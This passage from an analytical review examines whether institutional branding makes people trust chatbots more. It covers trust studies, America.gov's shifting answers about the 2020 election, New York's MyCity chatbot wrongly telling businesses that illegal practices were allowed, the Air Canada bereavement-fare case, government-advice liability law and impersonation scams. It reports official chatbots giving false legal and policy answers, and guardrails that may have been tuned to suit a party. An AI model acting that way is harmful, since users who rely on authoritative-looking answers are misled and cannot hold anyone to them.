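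In interviews, workers said that the formal tone interrupted their routine. One recalled that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared". But they didn't enjoy the official voice, which some said felt strict or as though it was checking up on them. When they chose between pairs of chatbots, the official one won 11 of its 61 comparisons and the storyteller won 53. Workers were also most likely to follow errors from the most popular voice, which is a risk for deployers that choose a voice by popularity.

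Another explanation, which has less to do with tone, is that putting the department's name on an error turned it into a claim these workers could refute. For example, the official chatbot wrongly said that, under the department's guidelines, ASHAs should stop insisting if a family refuses. The workers had trained on those guidelines and had 15 years of experience on average, so many would have known this was false. The storyteller said instead that a colleague had stopped counselling a family that resisted, which could easily be true and which nobody could check.

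The name, emblem, tone and wording all changed together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Wadhwa and colleagues call their measure behavioural trust, but the workers only answered yes or no to a mock-up and didn't treat any patients based on it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an official name makes people less critical in general. It is more consistent with the hospital studies, in which nurses who knew the drug mostly refused a doctor's dangerous order.

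Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested a professional title. They had 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a fictional patient asked for health advice. Depending on the group, the advice came from a licensed human nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. The advice itself did not depend on the source, as Landrum confirmed to Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*. Participants then rated how credible the advice was, from 1 to 5, and whether the patient should take it, from 1 ("definitely no") to 4 ("definitely yes"). These are the averages for the scenarios about diet and chest pain:

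| Source | Should take the advice (1–4) | Credibility (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.36 | 3.53 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.20 | 3.13 |
| ChatGPT | 3.22 | 3.21 |

The nursing title did not detectably increase the AI's credibility. The published intervals imply that, compared with ChatGPT, the title's effect was between a loss of about 0.21 points and a gain of about 0.05. Any benefit was therefore trivial at most, which makes this null result much more informative than those from experiments with a few dozen people. Inattention can't explain the result, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed to identify the source. The content of the advice mattered more than the title. Medically accurate advice scored 3.46 for credibility when it matched common sense and 3.12 when it went against it.

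However, the experiment compared an unfamiliar title with ChatGPT, a well-known brand, rather than with an anonymous chatbot. No hospital or health service backed the AI nurse. Participants also judged what someone else should do. None of the advice was wrong, so the study can't show whether a title leads people to follow wrong advice.

People may also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Those who were more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but there was no such link for ChatGPT. The analysis was exploratory and the correlation is weak, but the pattern resembles engaged followership's prediction that the same authority cue will affect people differently depending on whom they identify with.

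In China, *Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025) asked 318 people to imagine using an official website to find out a government agency's office hours. Participants who read that a chatbot would answer were less willing to use the service and saw more risk in it than those who read that a human official would answer, but they did not trust it significantly less. A government's name evidently doesn't make its chatbot as attractive as its staff, even for a question about opening times. About 90% of the participants had a university degree and 62% used AI tools often, so they might be expected to like chatbots more than most people do.

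### How much people said they trusted it

The results most favourable to institutional branding come from questions about trust. Hannig and colleagues surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that had introduced its own chatbot in late 2024. The chatbot's default model was GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT at the time. The main comparison used the 116 respondents who regularly used both systems and rated each on the same five-point scales:

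| Measure | University chatbot | ChatGPT | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 |
| Perceived hallucinations | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 |
| Careful checking | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | 0.04 (not significant) |

Hallucinations are plausible statements that the model made up. The effect size *d* is the average difference between each person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so the differences in trust and perceived hallucinations are fairly large and the difference in privacy concerns is very large.

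Respondents thought the two chatbots were equally useful, which suggests that the university's name had little effect on how capable they thought the system was. They seem to have believed the university would be more careful with their data. They had some reason to, because the university kept chats out of model training and processed the data under European privacy law.

They had less reason to think that the university's chatbot made fewer things up. Hannig and colleagues asked both systems 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, the university's chatbot was right 71.9% of the time and ChatGPT 70.1%. The six-answer gap on TruthfulQA could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the university's chatbot was less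 truthful, but neither test supports the users' impression.

Respondents said they checked both systems carefully, and the scores for checking were similar. But the three questions on the scale were poorly related to one another (a reliability of about 0.41, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), so the scale could have missed a real difference. The study also didn't record whether respondents actually checked anything.

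A good deal besides the logo distinguished the two chatbots:

- The university had set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero.
- ChatGPT displayed a permanent warning that it can make mistakes, while the university's chatbot had one only on its login page.
- The university offered training sessions and support materials.
- ChatGPT could search the web and read files, and people used it far more for private purposes.
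- Every respondent rated the university's chatbot first.

The respondents had also volunteered, and the researchers recruited some of them on the university's chatbot page, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The university let users switch to other models, which could have affected the results, but the results were the same among the 68 people who had never switched.

When Hannig and colleagues compared 70 people who regularly used only the university's chatbot with 217 who regularly used only ChatGPT, the difference in trust was no longer significant. This weakens the finding but doesn't overturn it, since people who use only ChatGPT presumably chose it because they trust it, and that could hide an effect of the university's name.

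A survey of visitors to Canada.ca, the Canadian government's main website, had a similarly favourable result. In July 2024, the government asked 1,513 Canadians which of three AI chat tools they would trust most (Government of Canada, 2025). Of these, 47% chose a custom Canada.ca tool, 20% chose Google's and 10% chose Microsoft's Bing, while 23% trusted all three equally. The government's account calls the 47% a majority, though it is just under half.

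The pictures also showed the three tools giving different replies to someone still waiting for a passport. The Canada.ca tool asked when the person had applied and then linked to a page for checking the application. Google's gave a short summary of processing times with links to sources, and Bing's listed general guidelines with no source at the top. Someone could prefer the Canada.ca tool simply because its reply was better. The respondents had also already chosen to visit Canada.ca.

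Their comments suggest that the name appealed to them because they expected a government tool to have the most up-to-date information, which is a belief about the government's expertise rather than its right to command. The 957 visitors from other countries answered in much the same way, which fits that explanation. Stated trust is also weak evidence of use. The Government of Canada (2025) later tested a real chatbot under a notice that its answers were not official advice, and at most 2% of visitors clicked a banner inviting them to use it.

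### Does trust in the institution carry over?

People could trust a branded chatbot more for many reasons, such as better privacy or a cleaner design. If the cause is trust transfer, the people who trust the institution most should favor its chatbot over a rival by the largest margin.

Hannig and colleagues tested this and found no significant effect. Their model can be written as

trust in a chatbot = 3.08 + 0.53 × *U* + 0.27 × *T* + 0.07 × *U* × *T*

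where *U* is 1 for the university's chatbot and 0 for ChatGPT, and *T* is how far a person's trust in the university is above or below average. Each extra point of trust in the university went with 0.34 points more trust in its chatbot (0.27 + 0.07). But it also went with 0.27 points more trust in ChatGPT, which the university had nothing to do with. The remaining 0.07 is the part that would count as trust transfer, and it was not significant (*p* = 0.44).

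The simplest explanation is that some people trust both universities and software more than others do. But the test was not very sensitive. The 95% interval for the last term runs from about −0.10 to 0.23, so the data are compatible with both no transfer and a fair amount of it. The study included fewer than half of the planned 250 people who used both systems.

*Trusting Humans or Bots?* found that people whose trust in the government was one standard deviation higher reported about 0.36 standard deviations more trust in the online service and saw less risk in it. Trust in the service was strongly related to willingness to use it. The link between trust in government and trust in the service was weaker for the chatbot than for the human official. The paper's explanation is that people can identify who is accountable when a human official makes a mistake, but a chatbot has no legal standing,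 so it is unclear who would answer for its mistakes.

Yet every participant in this study imagined a government service, with no equivalent of ChatGPT for comparison, so the results can't show whether those who trusted the government would have trusted a private company's chatbot just as much. In the German data, a similar link was mostly general. The Chinese researchers randomly showed participants either good or bad news about the government. Comparing those two groups directly would give stronger evidence on whether raising trust in the government raises trust in its chatbot, but the published model instead relates participants' questionnaire answers to one another.

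The study's finding about risk is also hard to interpret. The paper says that trust carries over more strongly to a chatbot than to a human only when people perceive little risk, but its coefficients, as it describes them, seem to imply the opposite.

An institution's name may also make people trust AI in general more. In the BIT trial, people who had seen a chatbot on a government page afterwards rated AI as more trustworthy. The figure was 46% in the control group and between 53% and 59% in the chatbot groups according to the presentation slides, but 56% and 63% according to the online write-up. Support for government use of AI on similar problems rose from 63% to an average of 75%. BIT suggests that the trusted setting may have made the tool more credible, but people with a chatbot also found the task easier, which could explain the change even if the government's name had no effect.

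In the control group, 92% found the information on the page trustworthy, compared with 90% and 89% in the groups with the large chatbots. An institution that puts its name on an AI tool might therefore lose a little trust in its own content, even when the tool makes no mistakes.

### The experiment that is missing

These studies differ most in what they changed between one group, or one chatbot, and the next:

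| Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Landrum and colleagues | Name and description of the source | The advice |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Name, emblem, tone and wording | The basic health information |
| Degachi and colleagues | Writing style | Facts, error and links |
| Hannig and colleagues | The whole product | The default model |
| Government of Canada | Name and answer | The question |
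| BIT | Presence and design of a chatbot | The government page |
| *Trusting Humans or Bots?* | Human or chatbot, good or bad news | The government service |
| Lit and colleagues | Good or bad advice | The chatbot's description |

Of the eight studies, only Landrum and colleagues changed a label and nothing else, and that label was a professional title with no institution named. The Indian study used a real institution's name and included wrong answers, but it changed too many things at once to isolate the name's effect. None of the eight put an institution's name on otherwise identical AI advice and recorded what people did.

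Such an experiment could present the same chatbot to some participants as an unnamed assistant and to others as their city's assistant. Participants' pay would depend on their decisions, and they would be free to look things up, so researchers could observe whether they checked the advice instead of asking them. The advice should contain planted errors, only some of which participants could recognise from their own knowledge. That would show whether the official name or their knowledge of the guidelines led the Indian health workers to resist errors in official advice.

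More groups would help explain any effect. Showing one group a well-known supermarket's name would test whether familiarity matters, and asking another group questions outside the city's field would test whether expertise does. Showing the city's name with a commanding tone to one group and a plain tone to another would separate two things that Wadhwa and colleagues had to change together. Researchers should also measure people's trust in the city and in an unrelated organisation beforehand, to distinguish trust transferred from the city from a general tendency to trust.

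The experiment would have to be fairly large, because what matters most is the gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. Suppose that people follow 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones from an unnamed assistant, and that the city's name raises the second figure to 60%. The gap then shrinks from 30 points to 20. If each person judges one right answer and one wrong answer, and the two judgments are independent, the variance of the difference is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41 without the name and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.40 with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, each group needs about

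(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.41 + 0.40) / 0.10² ≈ 635 people

Having each person judge several answers would reduce the number of participants needed. Landrum and colleagues recruited about 500 people for each of their three labels, so an ordinary research budget could cover the cost.

A city or university could also run a more limited version on its own website by hiding its logo from a random half of visitors and comparing how many in each group complete the right form or open the linked rules. It couldn't ethically plant wrong answers there.

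## What official chatbots have told the public

Official chatbots make mistakes that no researcher planted. News reports and court decisions show which errors appeared under an institution's name and who was held responsible for them.

### America.gov and the 2020 election

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a website where people ask an AI chatbot about federal services instead of searching each agency's pages. Visitors need no account and can type or speak questions about anything from replacing a Social Security card to registering a business, according to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026). A White House team built the site, the General Services Administration (GSA) operates it, and the chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The site tells visitors that "Every answer comes from official government websites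 with links to the original sources."

Reporters quickly tested the America.gov chatbot on subjects where President Trump disputes the record. When the Associated Press asked about fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely says he won, the chatbot replied that official sources did not show widespread fraud that changed the outcome. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, lists several other answers that Trump would probably dislike. The chatbot attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions and said the "Department of Defense" was in the Pentagon, although Trump had ordered it renamed the Department of War.

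The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the AP repeated its question about the election, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply about whether Trump had faced impeachment or a felony conviction. The next day, staff at the news site Axios got conflicting results, which Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, describes:

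| When | Who asked about the 2020 election | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at launch | Axios | Biden won |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | AP | Refusal |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | Refusal |
| 30 September | Axios editor in New Jersey | Refusal |
| 30 September | Axios colleague in Arkansas | Biden won |
| 30 September, at publication that afternoon | Lotz | Biden won |

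David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Axios that there could be innocent reasons for this. A question about an election might be borderline too political for the model, so whether it replies could vary by chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle the question differently, or the site might be reusing stored replies, which it can do for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, also thought chance could explain it, but said the site's guardrails might be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

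Fortune blamed the White House for the refusals in its headline. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) was more careful, saying it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. On the day of the refusals, the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, so it cannot have been under an effective ban on contradicting him. A narrower change, limited to elections and similar subjects, is quite plausible given the timing of the first refusals. The GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the guardrails, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

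An ordinary user has little chance of noticing a change like this. If a city rewrites a web page, someone can compare it with a saved copy. A chatbot has no fixed page, and its replies vary even when nobody has changed anything. Suppose that it names the winner in 90% of chats on one day and 50% on the next. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop, someone would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.4² ≈ 17 chats a day

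The stored replies make this harder because two identical questions asked within two hours may return the same text and count as only one test. Spacing 17 questions two hours apart would take 32 hours. Changing the wording might avoid the stored replies, but Axios found that the wording sometimes affected the answer too. A newsroom with staff in several states can manage such a test, as Axios partly did, but it would learn only that the answers had changed, not who changed them or why.

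### Whose voice it is

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, posted a screenshot of the chatbot's reply about Biden and called it a "straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". His joke depends on a real confusion about who is speaking. Civil servants wrote the documents that the chatbot draws on, often under earlier presidents. The current administration controls the site and the chatbot's instructions, and two private companies built the models that generate the replies. The views of these groups can conflict, as they did over the Pentagon, but the reader sees a single reply on a government website.

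Scribner reports that the site also assures visitors that third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers. This may mean only that nobody can pay for a favourable answer. Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with the site's use of Gemini and Grok, because a model's developer affects how well the model reads a source and which parts it leaves out.

Relying on official sources doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the people in charge of an agency can change what it publishes. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions on subjects such as autism and vaccines and got both right and wrong answers. The chatbot's health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines. One of them, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, revised its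 website in November 2025 to dispute the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, although large studies support that statement. A chatbot that accurately reported the government's position from the revised page would give users bad medical information.

A chatbot's refusal to answer can also mislead people. The chatbot told Lotz that it does not provide "political commentary, including election results". The certified result of a presidential election is an official record, but a reader who sees the government's website classify it as commentary could conclude that the result is a matter of opinion.

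The early answers may have made the chatbot more credible by contradicting the president. People tend to believe a source more when it goes against its own interests, and a government website that does so looks independent of him. A user who saw the site this way might then have trusted it about her Medicare plan. Whether anyone reasoned this way is unknown, because the reporting covers the chatbot's replies but not the public's reaction. If the engaged followership theory is right, the reaction would also have depended on whether people identified with the president or with the agencies whose documents the chatbot cited.

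### New York's permission to break the law

New York City's business chatbot, MyCity, made errors on more ordinary matters. Besides its wrong answer about housing vouchers, it told a user that taking a cut of workers' tips was allowed, according to Futurism's *Fight City Hall*. TechRadar reported that it also said businesses could refuse cash, which city law forbids in most shops, and gave wrong information about the minimum wage.

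Futurism notes that MyCity could recite some other city laws correctly. This made the errors harder to catch. A café owner who tested the chatbot on a rule she already knew might well have got the right answer, and then trusted its answer about tips more.

The answers about vouchers, tips and cash all allowed the owner to do something the law prohibits. Such errors may not be typical of the chatbot's mistakes, since reporters naturally pick them out, but an owner has little motive to check them. The dice experiment with advice to lie suggested that people may simply want an excuse. An owner who was already tempted to take the tips could use the city's website as an excuse, and a better one than most, without feeling any deference to the city.

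The city kept the chatbot on its official site after the first reports (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City’s AI chatbot*). Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems, promised to fix them, and said New York would have "the best chatbot system on the globe" (The City, 2024). Meanwhile, the city added warnings that the chatbot later contradicted.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the project early in 2026, mainly as an example of waste. He cited the $500,000 chatbot while explaining a $12 billion budget gap, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The chatbot cost about 0.004% of that gap, so the saving was mostly symbolic. The reasons for closing it mattered less to business owners than the wrong answers it had already given, because taking a chatbot offline does not alert anyone still following its advice.

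A 2025 city law could help with that problem. It requires an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would assess the algorithms that city agencies use and set up a process for public complaints and corrective action. The office was due by June 2026. In July, City & State found no sign that it existed, although the budget included money for six employees.

### Tests of GOV.UK Chat

The British government tested its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, on a limited group of users before offering it widely. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the government website GOV.UK, built the chatbot with a model from OpenAI to answer questions using the site's own pages. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), GDS reported that nearly 70% of users in a pilot found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied.

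GDS also had experts assess the answers and concluded that they weren't accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. The chatbot made things up in a few cases. The 70% measures how the answers struck people who mostly couldn't tell whether they were right, so putting it into the break-even formula as a 30% error rate would be a mistake.

When BIT described its own trial of chatbots on government pages, it noted that users trusted the answers highly despite warnings that they might be inaccurate. GDS found that some people underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care.

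This is among the clearest signs from a working chatbot that an official name can weaken a warning. It also counts against the idea that people trust official chatbots only because they expect someone to answer for mistakes. If that were true, a notice about errors should have worried them, though perhaps they took it for legal boilerplate. But users of ordinary chatbots also ignore warnings, and GDS had no comparison group using the same chatbot without the GOV.UK name. It inferred the name's effect from what users said rather than measuring it.

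In November 2024, the British government opened a larger trial of its chatbot to as many as 15,000 business users, who could open it from selected pages on topics such as tax and setting up a company. The government launched a GOV.UK phone app the following year and planned to add the chatbot to it later. New York had also offered its chatbot to business users, but it learned of many of the chatbot's errors from reporters.

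### The airline that had to pay

A Canadian dispute, unlike the New York and British cases, involved a person who acted on a wrong answer and could prove it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the airline's chatbot, travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied later, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

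The chatbot's message linked to a page that stated the policy correctly. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read that page, and that the airline wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took the second argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission".

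In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to establish five things:

1. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
3. Air Canada had been negligent in making it.
4. Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance had caused a loss.

On the fourth point, which covered the dispute over the link, the tribunal held that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another isn't. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

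The decision supports the expectation that an institution will be held responsible for what its chatbot says, at least when the institution is a business. But tribunals of this kind do not set binding precedents, and the sum was small. The chatbot also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that month, so the case concerns automated answers in general. The decision does not settle how a prominent warning about errors would have affected the finding that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. Moffatt had also kept a screenshot of the conversation, which many customers would not think to do.

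### Why a government's wrong answer usually binds nobody

Someone who relies on informal advice from a US agency is in a much weaker position than an airline passenger. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers asked a local committee acting for a federal insurer whether the insurer would cover their wheat. The committee knew they had reseeded most of the land and told them the whole crop qualified, but a published regulation excluded reseeded wheat. After a drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the insurer did not have to pay, because people who deal with the government must find out for themselves whether its agents are acting within their authority.

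The court applied similar reasoning to a public benefit in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his pension. The office gave him the old rule and an outdated form. He took on extra work, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court held that the government could not pay him, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, and a clerk's mistake doesn't change that authorisation.

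New York's state courts are also reluctant to bind a city to its officials' mistakes. In the 1980s, New York City gave a developer a permit for a 31-storey tower in Manhattan after officials misread a zoning map that limited the site to 19 floors. The state's highest court ruled in *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988) that the permit did not bind the city, partly because the developer could have discovered the error with reasonable diligence. The top 12 floors were later demolished. A café owner who relied on a reply from MyCity would be unlikely to get more protection than a developer with a formal permit, especially if the reply appeared beneath a notice that it was not legal advice. A court might still be lenient about the size of a fine.

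There are good reasons for these rules. If a clerk's mistakes could bind the government, clerks could in effect rewrite the law and spend public money without a vote. In *Richmond*, the court also worried that agencies would give the public less information if they were liable for errors. Chatbots strengthen both arguments, because one fault can produce the same wrong answer thousands of times, and determined users can rephrase a question until they get the answer they want.

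But the rules are based on the assumption that people will treat official advice with caution, and official chatbots give them reasons not to. Richmond did roughly what a careful person should do when he asked an official who dealt with such matters, got written material and followed it. He bore the harm from the wrong answer (*h* in the break-even formula), while the agency that made the mistake paid nothing. An agency in that position can save money with a chatbot that leaves its users worse off.

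### Advice that sounds simpler than the law

The American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined this mismatch in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), before agencies had chatbots based on large language models. They looked at tools such as the Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks taxpayers a series of questions before giving an answer, and Emma, a virtual assistant on the immigration agency's website. These tools used content that officials had prepared, so they didn't invent rules.

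Blank and Osofsky object to what they call "simplexity", in which a government presents complicated law as though it were simple, without changing the law or pointing out what it has left out. Printed tax guides can do this too, but Blank and Osofsky argue that automated tools make it more persuasive, because the answer is immediate, contains few qualifications and seems to apply to the user's own situation. Some answers depart from the law in the taxpayer's favour and others to the taxpayer's disadvantage. A taxpayer who is wrongly told that she can't claim a deduction may never find out that she overpaid.

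They also consider the effect unequal. Wealthy taxpayers have advisers who read the statute and can defend a more favourable position, while people who can't afford advisers rely on the simplified version but can't hold the government to it.

The argument for such tools is that many people would otherwise get no advice. Few taxpayers will read the statute, and a simplified answer that is right for most of them may do more good than an accurate one they can't understand. Blank and Osofsky do not propose abolishing the tools. Their later research for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, led to its Recommendation 2022-3, which encourages agencies to consider automated guidance but sets conditions on how they offer it.

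Several of the conditions address problems that later arose with America.gov and MyCity. Agencies should correct errors promptly and keep a public archive that identifies and explains updates. With such an archive, users of America.gov could have checked whether someone had changed how it handled election questions. Agencies should also let users get a written record of the conversation with the date and time. They should be open about the limits of the advice where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts.

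The Conference recommends that agencies consider whether a person who relied in good faith on a tool's answer should have a defence against penalties, and that they announce the decision prominently. An agency that believes it can depart from an answer its tool gave should state this in the tool itself. The Conference does not go as far as recommending that agencies honour their tools' answers, and it has no power to enforce its recommendations.

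A defence against penalties would be a compromise between *Moffatt* and *Richmond*. Suppose a tax agency's chatbot wrongly approves a deduction and the user underpays by $1,000. She would still owe the $1,000 and interest, so the chatbot would not have changed the tax law, but she would avoid the usual 20% inaccuracy penalty of $200. Federal law already requires the tax agency to cancel penalties caused by its own wrong written advice, but only if the advice answered a specific written request and the taxpayer had supplied adequate and accurate information. A chatbot's reply may not qualify.

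America.gov shows how much a chatbot's tone can differ from the legal effect of its answers. The site encourages users to be specific, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances", which is the personal quality that Blank and Osofsky warned about. Scribner reports that when Axios tried one of the site's suggested questions, about investing for a child, the chatbot first said it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then described what families typically do. A parent might take that description as the government's advice despite the disclaimer.

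The consequences could soon become more serious. America.gov could only answer questions at its launch, but Trump signed an executive order that day requiring agencies to help connect it to their services (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*). By early 2027, the site is supposed to let people complete forms and applications, including those for enrolling in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

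Suppose an official chatbot wrongly tells a 65-year-old woman that she can wait two years to join Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' visits. The penalty for joining late is 10% of the premium for each full year of delay. At the standard 2026 premium of $202.90 a month, she would pay about $40 extra a month, generally for as long as she has Part B.

Congress has made an exception to the usual rule here, allowing the government to undo an enrolment mistake that resulted from an error by a federal "officer, employee, or agent". When Congress wrote the statute, it had no reason to consider whether a chatbot, or the company that built its model, counts as an agent. The woman would also need evidence of what the chatbot had told her two years earlier. America.gov doesn't require an account, so she may have no record unless she saved the conversation.

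## Scams that impersonate officials and employers

Unlike an official chatbot that gives a wrong answer, which an institution chose to run, an impersonation scam has only the authority the victim believes it has. Crime reports show how much money scammers can make by claiming authority, but not how often the claim works.

### What victims report losing

The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), a public notice of 17 September, covers complaints to the bureau between January 2025 and July 2026. In those 19 months, nearly 61,000 people complained about scammers posing as police or government officials, and they reported losses of more than $1.6 billion. In most cases the scammer accused the victim of a crime, or of a connection to one, and threatened arrest or prosecution. The notice also gives figures for some particular stories, from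 which the average losses follow:

| Scammer's story | Complaints | Reported losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All impersonation of police or government | nearly 61,000 | over $1.6 billion | $26,000 |
| Missed jury duty or court date | 6,833 | nearly $36 million | $5,300 |
| Problem with a medical practitioner's licence | 3,322 | over $37 million | $11,000 |
| Expiring passport or licence | 496 | over $348,000 | $700 |
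| Threats from foreign police or diplomats | 1,809 | over $140 million | $77,000 |

The last group accounted for about 3% of the complaints but almost 9% of the losses. These scammers threaten immigrants and international students with extradition or the loss of a passport, and some wear fake police uniforms on sets built to look like government offices.

Losses are higher where the threat is worse, as we would expect if people comply because they fear a penalty. But the story also limits how much a scammer can ask for, since nobody would believe that a passport renewal costs $77,000. Foreign officials are also harder to check up on, and doctors have more money to lose than most people. A few enormous losses among many small ones, or complaints from people who paid nothing, may also distort the averages.

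### Why the complaints give no compliance rate

If every complaint came from someone who paid, the number of complaints would be

complaints = people approached × share who pay × share of payers who report

The FBI's figures count complaints but not scam attempts, so they can't show how often the scams succeed. Suppose one victim in ten reports the crime, so 61,000 complaints represent 610,000 victims. If scammers approached 10 million people, about 6% of them paid. If scammers made a billion attempts, including repeated calls to the same people, about 0.06% of the attempts succeeded.

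The share of victims who report the fraud is also unknown. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) points out that older victims may not realise they were defrauded, may forget, or may keep quiet out of shame or fear of losing their independence. The complaints also don't measure fraud committed with AI. The FBI notes that AI lets scammers appear as officials on video calls, but it doesn't give the share of cases in which they did.

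To get an actual rate, Yu and colleagues ran a mock scam on 644 older adults in the Chicago area, whose average age was nearly 86. In late 2021 they sent letters and emails from an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force", and a live agent then phoned each person up to twice. The agent said there was unusual activity on a file tied to the person's pension and health benefits.

Of the 644 people, 441 (68.5%) neither answered nor called back. Another 97 (15.1%) spoke to the agent but were sceptical, and 106 (16.4%) went along with the call. Nearly three-quarters of those 106 gave away personal information, and close to 5% of the whole sample provided the last four digits of their Social Security number.

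Among the 203 people who spoke to an agent, 52% went along. Most of those who didn't speak to one had not picked up the phone, which is good protection against scams but doesn't show whether they would have resisted authority. However, "went along" is a loose category that includes anyone who talked without voicing suspicion.

People who went along with the scam scored about the same on a trust questionnaire as those who were sceptical or never answered, but they knew less about scams. This suggests that a trusting character isn't the main weakness scammers exploit. It also fits studies of automation, which found a weak link between trust and reliance.

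Yu and colleagues think their rates are too low, because a criminal would use the name of a real agency. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group that heard the same story from a caller who didn't claim to speak for the government. The experiment therefore shows that a fake agency can get information from a sizable minority of older people, but not how much the claim to be an agency contributed.

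### The strip-search telephone hoaxes

In the decade before 2004, long before voice cloning was cheap, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded managers at American fast-food restaurants to detain and strip-search employees. According to press accounts, there were about 70 such calls across some 30 states.

The best-known case took place at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004. The caller told an assistant manager that an 18-year-old employee had stolen a purse. The assistant manager held the teenager in a back office for hours and took away her clothes. When the assistant manager had to return to work, she asked her fiancé to stand guard, and he sexually assaulted the teenager on the caller's instructions. The fiancé later went to prison.

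The call ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then phoned her boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and found that the boss had been asleep. In 2007 a jury ordered McDonald's to pay the employee $6.1 million after hearing that the company knew of earlier hoaxes and had not properly warned its restaurants.

The hoaxes resemble Hofling's telephoned orders to nurses, and the demands grew worse step by step, as in Milgram's procedure. The managers had only a voice and a claimed job title to go on. They had no money to gain, so their behavior can't be explained as using orders as an excuse to profit, the way a dice player can use an AI's advice as an excuse to lie for money.

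The 70 or so calls that reached the police or the press don't show that most managers would have obeyed, because a manager who hung up after ten seconds had little reason to tell anyone. Even in the Kentucky restaurant, some people refused. The case shows that a caller with nothing more than a telephone can get some people to go very far by claiming authority.

### Office, threat, urgency and isolation

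In the scams described in the FBI's notice, scammers claim an official position, threaten the victim, demand quick action and try to cut the victim off from other people. The claimed position makes the demand for money believable, because a court officer might seem to have the authority to ask for $5,000 to cancel an arrest warrant, while the same request from a stranger would be absurd.

A threat of arrest can make people pay even when they doubt that the caller is an official. Suppose someone thinks a call about jury duty is 90% likely to be a fraud. If she would pay more than $53,000 to avoid a real arrest, then paying $5,300 to avoid a 10% chance of one still seems worth it to her. She has complied, but her payment is poor evidence that she accepted the caller's authority. She has also overlooked the cheaper option of hanging up and calling the court herself.

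Some impostors offer protection instead of threatening punishment. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced an indictment of defendants who allegedly persuaded victims to convert savings into gold or other currency and hand it to supposed federal agents for safekeeping. Prosecutors say the group obtained or tried to obtain more than $3 million from at least five people. Compliance seems to depend more on the claimed office in this kind of scam, since people don't usually give their savings to a stranger to look after.

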